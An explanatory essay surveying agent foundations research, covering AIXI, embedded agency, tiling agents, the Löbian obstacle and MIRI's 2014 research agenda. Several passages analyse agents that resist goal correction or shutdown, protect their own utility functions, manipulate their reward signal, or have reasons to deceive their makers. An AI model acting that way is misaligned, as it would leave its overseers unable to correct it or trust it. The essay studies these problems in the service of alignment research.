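# Which theoretical questions agent foundations research should address

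## What kinds of question can be asked about agents

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what agents are and how they do, or should, reason, choose and change. Most people who do it hope to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that are good for people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, gave the field its name. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They doubted that testing alone could establish this, because a very capable system will meet situations, and find strategies, that its testers never thought of, so they also wanted a formal understanding of why such a system would behave well. Researchers still disagree about what that understanding would have to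 cover.

### Agents and expected utility

In philosophy an agent is, very generally, a being with the capacity to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry also discusses intentions and the mental states that cause action. The mathematical notion leaves out intentions and mental states. For the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, an agent is a system that interacts with an environment in cycles, producing an action and then receiving a perception in each one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) uses "policy" for the rule that turns the history so far into the next action. A chess program and a person pressing buttons both have policies in this sense.

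*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the set-up with a game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

Take two of the player's options. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. To compare the guesses, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add:

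- guess one head: 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.50
- guess two heads: 0.25 × $1 + 0.75 × $0 = $0.25

A utility function gives each outcome a number. An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The numbers can stand for anything, not only money, and the theory doesn't determine which numbers an agent ought to have.

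But calculating the sum requires probabilities that the player may not know. If each coin lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%, so the better guess changes. A sensible player would watch the coins and adjust, which raises the questions of how fast to adjust and what beliefs to start from.

### Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

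Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general answer in 1964. He proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Soares (2015) describes the procedure in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length. When an observation arrives, the predictor discards every program that would have produced something else. It then gives each possible next observation a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that would produce it.

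The weights matter because more than one hypothesis always fits the data. Legg and Hutter give the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The rule 2k takes a shorter program, so a Solomonoff predictor gives 10 a higher probability than 58. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

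Hutter's AIXI combines this predictor with expected utility maximization. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI discards the programs that contradict its history. For each available action, it then calculates the total reward it expects up to some horizon if it chooses optimally afterward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight. It takes the action with the highest expected total, observes the result and repeats. It needs no separate rule for exploration. The expected total already includes any later reward gained from what an action teaches it, so AIXI explores when doing so raises the total.

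Legg and Hutter then turned the idea round into a definition of intelligence. In words, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols, the score Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

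Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and so weights of 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.0625, while a specialist that earns the full 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter judge the chess computer Deep Blue to have very low universal intelligence for the same reason, since it is superb at one fairly complex task but useless at nearly everything else.

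AIXI gets the highest possible score, more or less by construction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, explains that no agent beats AIXI on the weighted average across environments, though others can earn more in particular environments. Legg and Hutter give an example of the difference. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth, a bright player has settled on "Yes", and this time the man shoots him. A dim player who had noticed no pattern might have said "No" and lived.

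*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but disputes the weighting because it rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because program length does. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues concede that this may be more than a minor problem in practice.

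### Assumptions that later work rejects

AIXI assumes unlimited computation, and no computer can run it because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, K, in general. Hutter also designed a cut-down version, limited to programs of length l that run for time t, but its running time grows as t × 2^l, which is already about 10³⁰ times t when l is 100 bits. He still argued for starting from the ideal, because unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, since nobody has stated precisely what problem the driver is solving. On this view, a definition has to come before an algorithm, and AIXI is a candidate definition.

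AIXI is also outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but can't be touched by anything in the game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast such a player with an agent that is part of the world it acts on, smaller than that world and made of the same material. They call this second kind an embedded agent, and any real robot or program is one.

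Soares illustrates the difference with a game. A box holds ten prizes and will give an agent one. The agent could take all ten by cracking the box, but this requires a very heavy calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent runs hot. The reward now depends on how the agent thinks as well as on what it does, which the Legg-Hutter framework cannot represent. Capping computation does not fix the framework. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs running for at most t steps per turn. Checking them all takes the predictor more than t steps, so it does not consider any world that contains itself and assigns its own existence a probability of zero.

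Full AIXI has a similar problem. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI, and the usual guarantees don't hold in such a world. Genewein and colleagues say that a recent extension of the theory addresses this by including worlds with other universal agents among the agent's hypotheses.

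Finally, AIXI's score depends only on what it observes. Soares describes an agent that earns reward when its camera shows smiling human faces. A good enough optimiser will put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens and keep it there, but people care about whether anyone is happy, not what the camera shows. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions, partly because alignment may require goals that a user can specify. This is more general, but it doesn't solve the photograph problem, because two worlds that look the same to the agent still get the same utility.

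### Descriptive, normative and design questions

AIXI is an answer to a normative question, how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Descriptive questions are about what agents that exist, or are likely to exist, are like. Design questions are about how to build an agent with some desired property. Writers in the field usually distinguish only two kinds. Matt MacDermott's essay *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* sums up the normative side as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI" and contrasts it with the study of agents "in the wild". John Wentworth's *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* separates designing agents from describing them. A single case shows why three categories are better than two.

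Suppose an agent scores the future by the number of trees in a valley and can rewrite that rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) models this by having every action combine an outward move with a choice of the utility function (or policy) for the next step. The agent stays unchanged if it picks the same one again. Suppose the valley will end up with 100 trees and 20 birds if the agent keeps its rule, but 30 trees and 500 birds if it switches to counting birds.

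Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on which rule it uses to score the two futures. If it judges both by its current rule, it compares 100 with 30 and keeps the goal. If it judges each future by the rule it would hold in that future, it compares 100 with 500 and switches. Bill Hibbard proved a general result about the first case in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011): an agent that evaluates changes by its current utility function will not choose to modify that function. Soares and Fallenstein take the incentive to preserve one's preferences to be the default. Hibbard's theorem does not establish whether a given neural network or human being works like his agent. Establishing that requires examining the system or showing that the process that produced it tends to produce agents of that sort.

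Judged by expected utility, with trees as the utility, the agent should keep its goal. That changes if a donor can read the agent's code and will plant 200 more trees if the goal written there is "birds". Switching now yields 230 trees against 100, so a perfect tree-maximiser would stop caring about trees. AIXI never faces an offer like this, because nothing in its world can read its code. Working out what an ideal agent does when its own make-up has consequences is one of the harder normative problems. With or without the donor, the theory doesn't address whether trees were worth wanting.

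Now suppose the builders meant birds and wrote "trees" by mistake. They want to correct the agent, but under its present rule, accepting the correction would mean 70 fewer trees. How could they have built it to accept? They could have added a bonus for accepting. With a bonus worth 60 trees, the agent would still resist (90 against 100), and with one worth 80, it would have a reason to provoke the correction (110 against 100). A bonus of exactly 70 would make it indifferent, but only as long as everyone's estimates hold. Soares and Fallenstein pose the same problem with a shutdown button: find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Willingness to be corrected is called corrigibility. Here the normative answer creates the builders' problem, because the better the agent is at doing what it should by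 its own preferences, the harder it is to correct.

### The two disputes

Which of these questions the field treats as central affects what counts as a result. Wentworth points out that a designer needs only one design that works, and wants it to have the strongest properties possible. Someone describing agents needs to show that every system of a certain kind has a certain form, and will accept weaker properties if real systems have them. For example, he thinks logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with finite resources, is a major step for design but not much help in describing bacteria or cats.

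MacDermott compares the most ambitious hopes for descriptive and normative work. Descriptive work would let someone find the goals in a neural network's weights and check or even edit those goals. Normative work would explain ideal agency so well that people could build an aligned system by hand, "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". By early 2023 he thought the normative hope had faded because ordinary AI was advancing too fast. He still saw a reasonable case that ideal agency is easier to understand than agency in practice and might supply most of the insight. Some of his readers disagreed, and one called the normative research largely misguided.

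The other dispute is whether to ask about agency in general or about aligned systems in particular. Soares and Fallenstein chose the narrower question. Many people were already working to make AI more capable, and Soares and Fallenstein feared that powerful systems would arrive before anyone knew how to use them safely, so they looked for tools that would help with aligned systems specifically. Wentworth came to the subject wanting to describe organisms, neural networks and markets as agents. He argues that this bears directly on alignment because pointing a machine at human values requires a theory of how things made of atoms can want anything. The value of the general approach depends largely on whether such different things have enough in common to support one theory. If they do, research on bacteria could help us understand an AI system that nobody has built yet. Otherwise, the general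 theory may be true but of little use for aligning that system.

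## Before 2014: Self-modification and stable goals

The people who started the field had in mind a machine that rewrites its own program. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine cleverer than people could design a machine cleverer still. Soares and Fallenstein credit him with the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement speeds up the next. Good thought that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But the programmers can inspect only the first version, and the version that matters might be the thousandth, most of which machines will have written.

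The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a rigorous design for a self-rewriting machine in *Gödel Machines*, a report he first issued in 2003. His survey of the history of AI, *2006* (2007), describes how the machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its own initial program, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function they choose. A search routine then works through pairs of a proof and a program. When it finds a proof that a rewrite by the paired program would raise expected utility, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change any part of the machine, including the search routine. Schmidhuber shows that each rewrite is the best available by the machine's own utility function, because the proof must establish that switching now is better than searching longer for an alternative. The machine will pass over a helpful rewrite if its value can't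 be proved from the axioms.

Schmidhuber left the choice of utility function to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose goals are good for people and stay that way through every rewrite. This requires a very low error rate. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Testing can hardly push the error rate low enough. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky pointed to chip designers, who use machine-checked proofs because they can't patch a chip after it ships. He thought a self-improving AI might check its own rewrites in the same way.

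The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that progress would more likely come from many projects trading improvements than from one machine rewriting itself many times. If he was right, people would have more chances to notice a corrupted goal.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Yudkowsky's plan would be hopeless if agents tended to abandon their goals as they improved. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that they would keep them. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), he asked whether a system would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement, and concluded that such systems would converge on the rational agent of economics. His 2008 talk, published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), gives the example of a chess program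 whose owners also want it to play checkers. Before the program can act, it has to settle how much each game counts, and a utility function settles this for all such conflicts at once.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) gives the full argument. A system with goals can usually achieve more by improving itself. To do this sensibly, it needs a criterion for improvement, so it will make its goals explicit as a utility function. A future version with a different utility function would work toward something else, which scores badly by its current function, so almost any such system will try to protect its utility function. Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

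The argument assumes an agent that foresees the results of changing its goal and judges them by its current goal, unlike the tree-counter that switched to birds. It doesn't apply to a system that never represents its goals or can't predict the effects of editing them. Omohundro himself listed exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, so that the agent gains by changing it. Storing the function might take up so much of a small system's memory that the system does better by deleting the parts about very unlikely events. An agent might also change its preferences to make a threat believable, much as the tree-counter did for the donor who could read its code.

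An agent can also lose a goal that it wants to keep. Suppose an upgrade would double the number of trees an agent can plant, but might make it lose interest in trees and plant none. The upgrade raises the expected number of trees as long as the chance of losing interest is below one half, so the agent would accept a 40% risk even though its makers might not. An agent might also want to pass on its goal but not know how.

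### When the world model changes

A goal can stop referring to anything even if an agent preserves it through every rewrite of itself. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of objects and states in a model of the world. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal is defined by its perceptions, but de Blanc rejects this solution because such an agent may manipulate its reward, as in the example of the photograph of smiling faces.

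His alternative translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. A search chooses this translation together with one in the other direction, so that the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action does and what the agent will see.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best of ten searches matched the ends to the ends, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The right end therefore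 keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.496. Nothing in either model shows whether the programmer would agree with these values. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent can see the right end under both theories. A goal such as making people happy doesn't correspond to any sensor reading. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and he wanted to raise the question rather than settle it. MIRI later made this question part of a problem called ontology identification.

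### The Löbian obstacle

The central technical problem of the period comes from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent design "tiles" if it approves successors of the same design, the way one tile repeats across a floor. An agent that rewrites itself counts as building a successor.

Their agent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. It has a goal G, and takes an action b only after finding a proof in T of "if b, then G". For example, G might be that a valley keeps at least 100 trees. The agent will open a sluice gate once it has proved that doing so will leave at least 100 trees.

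Now suppose that the agent could hand the valley over to a faster successor, which uses the same T and the same rule. Handing over is an action too, so the agent needs a proof that G will hold if it does this. It can try to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code lets it take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. Suppose that the successor takes some action b.
3. Then T proves "if b, then G".
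4. So it is true that if b, then G.
5. So G holds.

The step from 3 to 4 is the hard one. The agent has not seen the successor's proof, so it has to prove in T that whatever T proves about such actions is true. The gap is easy to miss. A commenter on Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested that the agent need only state that its successor will never act without a proof of safety, which is line 1 and something the agent can already prove. Another critic wanted a proof of safety for every modification, and was told in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* that MIRI's work had started from that idea.

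The agent could avoid the gap by checking each of the successor's proofs itself, but then it would gain little from having a successor. A better reasoner is useful because it finds proofs its maker has not found. An agent must therefore be able to trust a successor on general grounds, without predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who doubted that an author could write characters cleverer than himself.

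In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules out the missing step. The theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can also prove φ itself.

The proof uses three properties of T. If T proves a statement, it also proves that it does so (call this N). T can prove that its proofs chain together: if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ (K). And T can prove that □φ implies □□φ (4). Arithmetic also allows sentences that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence L which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

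1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by N and K.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by K.
4. □L → □□L, by 4.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. L, because line 6 is what L is equivalent to.
8. □L, from line 7 by N.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument works for any sentence φ. For example, φ could be "if the successor burns the valley, at least 100 trees will be left". If T contains the general principle that whatever it proves is true, then T proves this sentence, along with the corresponding sentence for any other action. It also proves "0 = 1", a contradiction from which every statement follows. So an agent that adds the principle will find a "proof" in favour of any action. Without the principle, the agent can't use the five-step argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named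 this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can, however, trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be a system T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five generations, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand generations. Adding infinite levels doesn't remove the limit, because any descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that index the levels) is finite. Each generation also reasons in a weaker system than its maker, which is undesirable for self-improvement.

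### Partial repairs

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a limited solution in which the second agent can prove theorems but not act on them. The first agent then has to accept only particular conclusions, which Weaver's system can already handle, instead of vouching in advance for every judgement the second might make. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean putting part of its code off limits. But under this restriction, the second agent can only assist the first and can't replace it.

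Benya Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same system in every generation. It adds to T a symbol κ for a whole number that T leaves unspecified, and changes the goal to "at least 100 trees for the next κ years". It also adds a weaker principle of trust, under which if κ is above zero and T proves a statement about κ, the statement is true of κ − 1. If a successor would take over after a year, the agent checks the first year itself. The successor will act only on a proof that the trees last κ years, so the agent can conclude that they last κ − 1 years after the successor takes over. With the first year, this makes the κ years that the agent had to prove. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove.

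Löb's theorem does not apply here, because the agent's trust always stops one step short of what T proves. The new principle is also sound. It holds trivially when κ is 0, so everything T proves is true of 0. The principle therefore holds when κ is 1, so everything T proves is true of 1, and so on for each larger number. However, the guarantee covers any finite number of years but no goal without a deadline.

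Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe an agent with the open-ended goal of pressing a button at some point, no matter when. If the agent fully trusts its later self, it can reason that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it can safely leave the button alone today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. A design therefore needs enough trust in its later self to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but not so much that it can put off its task forever.

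Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing certainty with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They proved that one can assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, so that the assignment is almost completely accurate about itself. Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. Take the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half". If its probability were below one half, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact, and so to the sentence itself, which is a contradiction. If its probability were above one half, the assignment would have to give the sentence probability 0, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and the assignment avoids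 the paradox by leaving it uncertain whether the probability is below one half. However, no program can compute such an assignment, and Fallenstein showed that an agent that relies on it can still procrastinate.

### Tiling without proofs

Later work mostly drops the demand for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoners. To see why it might fail, suppose "the agent believes φ" means that the agent gives φ a probability above 0.9. If it believes both φ and φ → ψ, it need only give ψ a probability above 0.8, so property K fails, and line 3 of the proof fails with it. Removing this obstacle does not prove that any agent tiles, and in 2024 Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* reported only a limited result, by Sam Eisenstat, for agents based on logical induction.

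Demski and colleagues define trust without using proof. One decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face. Under the standard decision theories, agents have reasons to rewrite themselves. For example, an agent may want to bind itself today to punish a breach of contract, because it knows that after a breach it will not think punishment is worthwhile.

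Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. It assumes that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, which excludes donors who read its code. Under this assumption, the agent can gain as much by choosing a behaviour directly as by rewriting itself to produce it, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes only one decision has no later self to trust.

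An agent that decides case by case can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If it thinks its other press is 80% likely to be red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. So it presses red, even though it would do better to rewrite itself to always press green.

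The main theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It then compares two options, forcing one later choice by self-modification or leaving it open. Forcing the choice is worth the same as behaving normally now and later making that choice anyway, which can't be worth more than the best possible pair of choices. If the agent expects its later self to do as well as that best pair, it has nothing to gain by forcing. That is a strong assumption. Suppose the best later move is worth 10, and the agent can already see a move worth 9.5. If it doubts its own future calculation and values the open choice at 9, it will want to force the move it can see. To avoid this, it must value the open choice at 10 before knowing which move it will make. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call the assumption almost a violation of the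 Vingean principle. The theorem also requires each modification to change exactly one choice and to work for certain.

Demski's January 2026 *Understanding Trust project update* calls his second paper, *Communication & Trust*, an incremental improvement. In that paper, the agent assigns some probability to any action disrupting its computation. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choices and shows that the average gain it expects from rewriting itself shrinks to zero as it learns. The result also requires either further assumptions about how choices in different situations are related or that the agent keep exploring. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought the claim that updateless agents approve of themselves was probably false. These theorems don't fully answer the commenter's doubts,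 which may concern cases that the assumptions exclude.

Work on the logical version also continues. *Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) describes a program that accepts only provably safe successors. The program fails to prove itself safe, but a small change restores its self-trust.

### Agents in general, or only provers?

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the obstacle extends well beyond theorem provers. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers often model knowledge and belief with logics that include properties N, K and 4. The usual logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referring sentences, Löb's proof applies and the agent knows everything, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief adds only that an agent never believes a contradiction. This is the statement □φ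 → φ with a contradiction for φ, so it fails in the same way. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

But these logics describe idealised believers, who accept every consequence of what they believe and are aware of every belief they hold. People don't reason like that, and an agent that acts on probabilities doesn't need to. So the contradiction is a problem only for agents that meet Löb's conditions. The Vingean principle applies more widely, since any agent that relies on a calculation it has not yet done must decide how far to trust the result. The chess-move assumption shows that probabilities don't settle this by themselves. But not every capable system has to approve a replacement for itself. One whose learning algorithm never changes could still improve a great deal. And a system that does rewrite itself can go by trial and error. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*,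 Wang, Piękos and colleagues selected coding agents by testing them, and found that a high benchmark score was an imperfect sign of how well an agent's descendants would improve.

In his mentoring project, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, Demski has since turned to modeling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when the first should trust the second. He says in *Coherent Care*, written while he was preparing his next tiling theorem, that he wants to cover shifts of ontology because the two inductors need not share concepts. This brings de Blanc's problem into the theory of trust.

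## 2014 to 2015: MIRI's list of questions and how it was chosen

In December 2014, MIRI published its first research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), in which trust in successors became one item on a longer list. Soares and Fallenstein were the first to state explicitly which theoretical problems the field should work on, and they explained how they had chosen them. Six supporting papers each covered one topic in more detail. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI retitled the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning systems. The new title began with "Agent Foundations", which became the name of the field.

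Soares and Fallenstein thought that the makers of a smarter-than-human system would need three things: an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals they give it, a way to correct the agent when they make mistakes, and a way to specify goals that are good for people. They called work on reliability "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). Four of the six topics belong to HRAD, because it had the most questions that people could already work on.

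### Four tests for a good problem

Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused and unsafe to delegate to machines.

A tractable problem is concrete enough that someone can make progress on it immediately. In 2014 nobody had a working design for a smarter-than-human system, so most of the work of aligning one could not begin. MIRI therefore chose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. The answers would be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

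An uncrowded problem is one that few people are studying and that ordinary AI research may not solve. MIRI thought program verification was crucial for reliable software but left it off the list because it already had an active research community.

They used "focused" to mean useful for designing aligned systems in particular, because they feared that powerful systems would be built before aligned ones. In the original version, Soares and Fallenstein added that this could tempt competing teams to cut corners.

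MIRI used the delegation test because it expected machines to eventually do much of the research, so people should concentrate on what they can't safely hand over. Computer vision is safe to delegate, since a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own sight were poor, and most agents would want to see better anyway. Designing correctable agents is unsafe to delegate because a system with reasons to deceive its makers can't be trusted to design one without such reasons.

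Handing a machine a task that nobody can define is also risky. People can ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, because they know the rule. Without probability theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and they would have trouble telling whether the machine had answered the right question.

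### Poe, Shannon and chess

To show why testing is not enough, Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. A search program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant.

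Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted to know exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and exactly why it should be expected to succeed. Theorists can't study why a particular system works until it exists, but they can state the problem beforehand.

Their model for this was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a mere mechanism could not play chess, as the Mechanical Turk was supposed to do. He compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

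In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess, given unlimited time. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until all the games end. It marks the final positions as wins, draws or losses. Then it works backward, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can secure. The full tree is far too big to build, but it defines what a shortcut should approximate. For instance, counting the pieces on each side gives a quick estimate of a position's value in the full tree.

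Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence a foundation of this kind. But the rules of chess define what counts as a position, a move and a win, whereas theorists still have to define the equivalents of all three for an agent that is part of the world. This makes the foundational work more necessary than it was in chess, but also less certain to succeed.

### Learning about the world from inside it

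The first problem on the list is naturalized induction. Bensinger contrasts "Cartesian" reasoners, which assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment, with naturalized ones, which do not. Solomonoff's predictor is Cartesian, and the problem is to find the corresponding theory for a predictor embedded in its environment. Soares divides the problem into three questions.

1. Which worlds should the predictor consider? Most computer programs don't contain the predictor, so it would be strange to judge it on them. But nobody has an exact definition of what it takes for a world to contain a given algorithm. The set must also include the real world, whatever its physics turns out to be. A definition that assumed Newton's laws would have left it out.
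2. What counts as learning well? An outside predictor can only watch, but an embedded one can change what it is predicting. Suppose that it earns points for predicting the brightness of a room. It could smash the lamp and predict darkness from then on. A theory must say whether that is a success, and whether the predictor should get credit for building better sensors.
3. How much weight should each world get? Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs. A naturalized theory needs an equivalent preference for simplicity among the worlds that could contain the predictor.

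A solution would give a score for embedded agents, as the Legg-Hutter measure does for agents outside their world. The score would probably be impossible to compute, like that measure, but it would define the task.

### The diamond problem

An agent could predict the world perfectly and still not know what its goal refers to. This problem is called ontology identification, and de Blanc's corridor was a small example of it. Soares and Fallenstein separate it from the difficulty of describing human values by considering an agent whose goal is to produce as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that are each bound to four other carbon atoms. But the agent's world-model might be any program that predicts its observations, and a solution would have to find the carbon atoms in that program.

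Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, works through attempts to do this with AIXI and unlimited computing power. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict, say, the input from a webcam. One of them may model every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in the program's code. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds fails the same way as rewarding an agent for pictures of smiling faces.

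The next attempt restricts the hypotheses to programs that all describe worlds of classical atoms in the same format. They represent each atom as a number for its element followed by a list of its neighbours. Carbon is 6, so the agent counts the 6s that have exactly four 6s on their lists. This count works in every world the hypotheses can describe. But real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, which none of the hypotheses can describe directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the agent's observations will be a world of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation, and its behaviour in the real world is hard to predict.

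A person who learned about nuclei would simply decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Nobody has a general formula for reinterpreting concepts this way. Some cases may not have a purely technical answer either. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so it is unclear whether it should count. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we know that they have some of the mental abilities of people but not others. A full physical or biological description of such cases would not settle what the goal should include.

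### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

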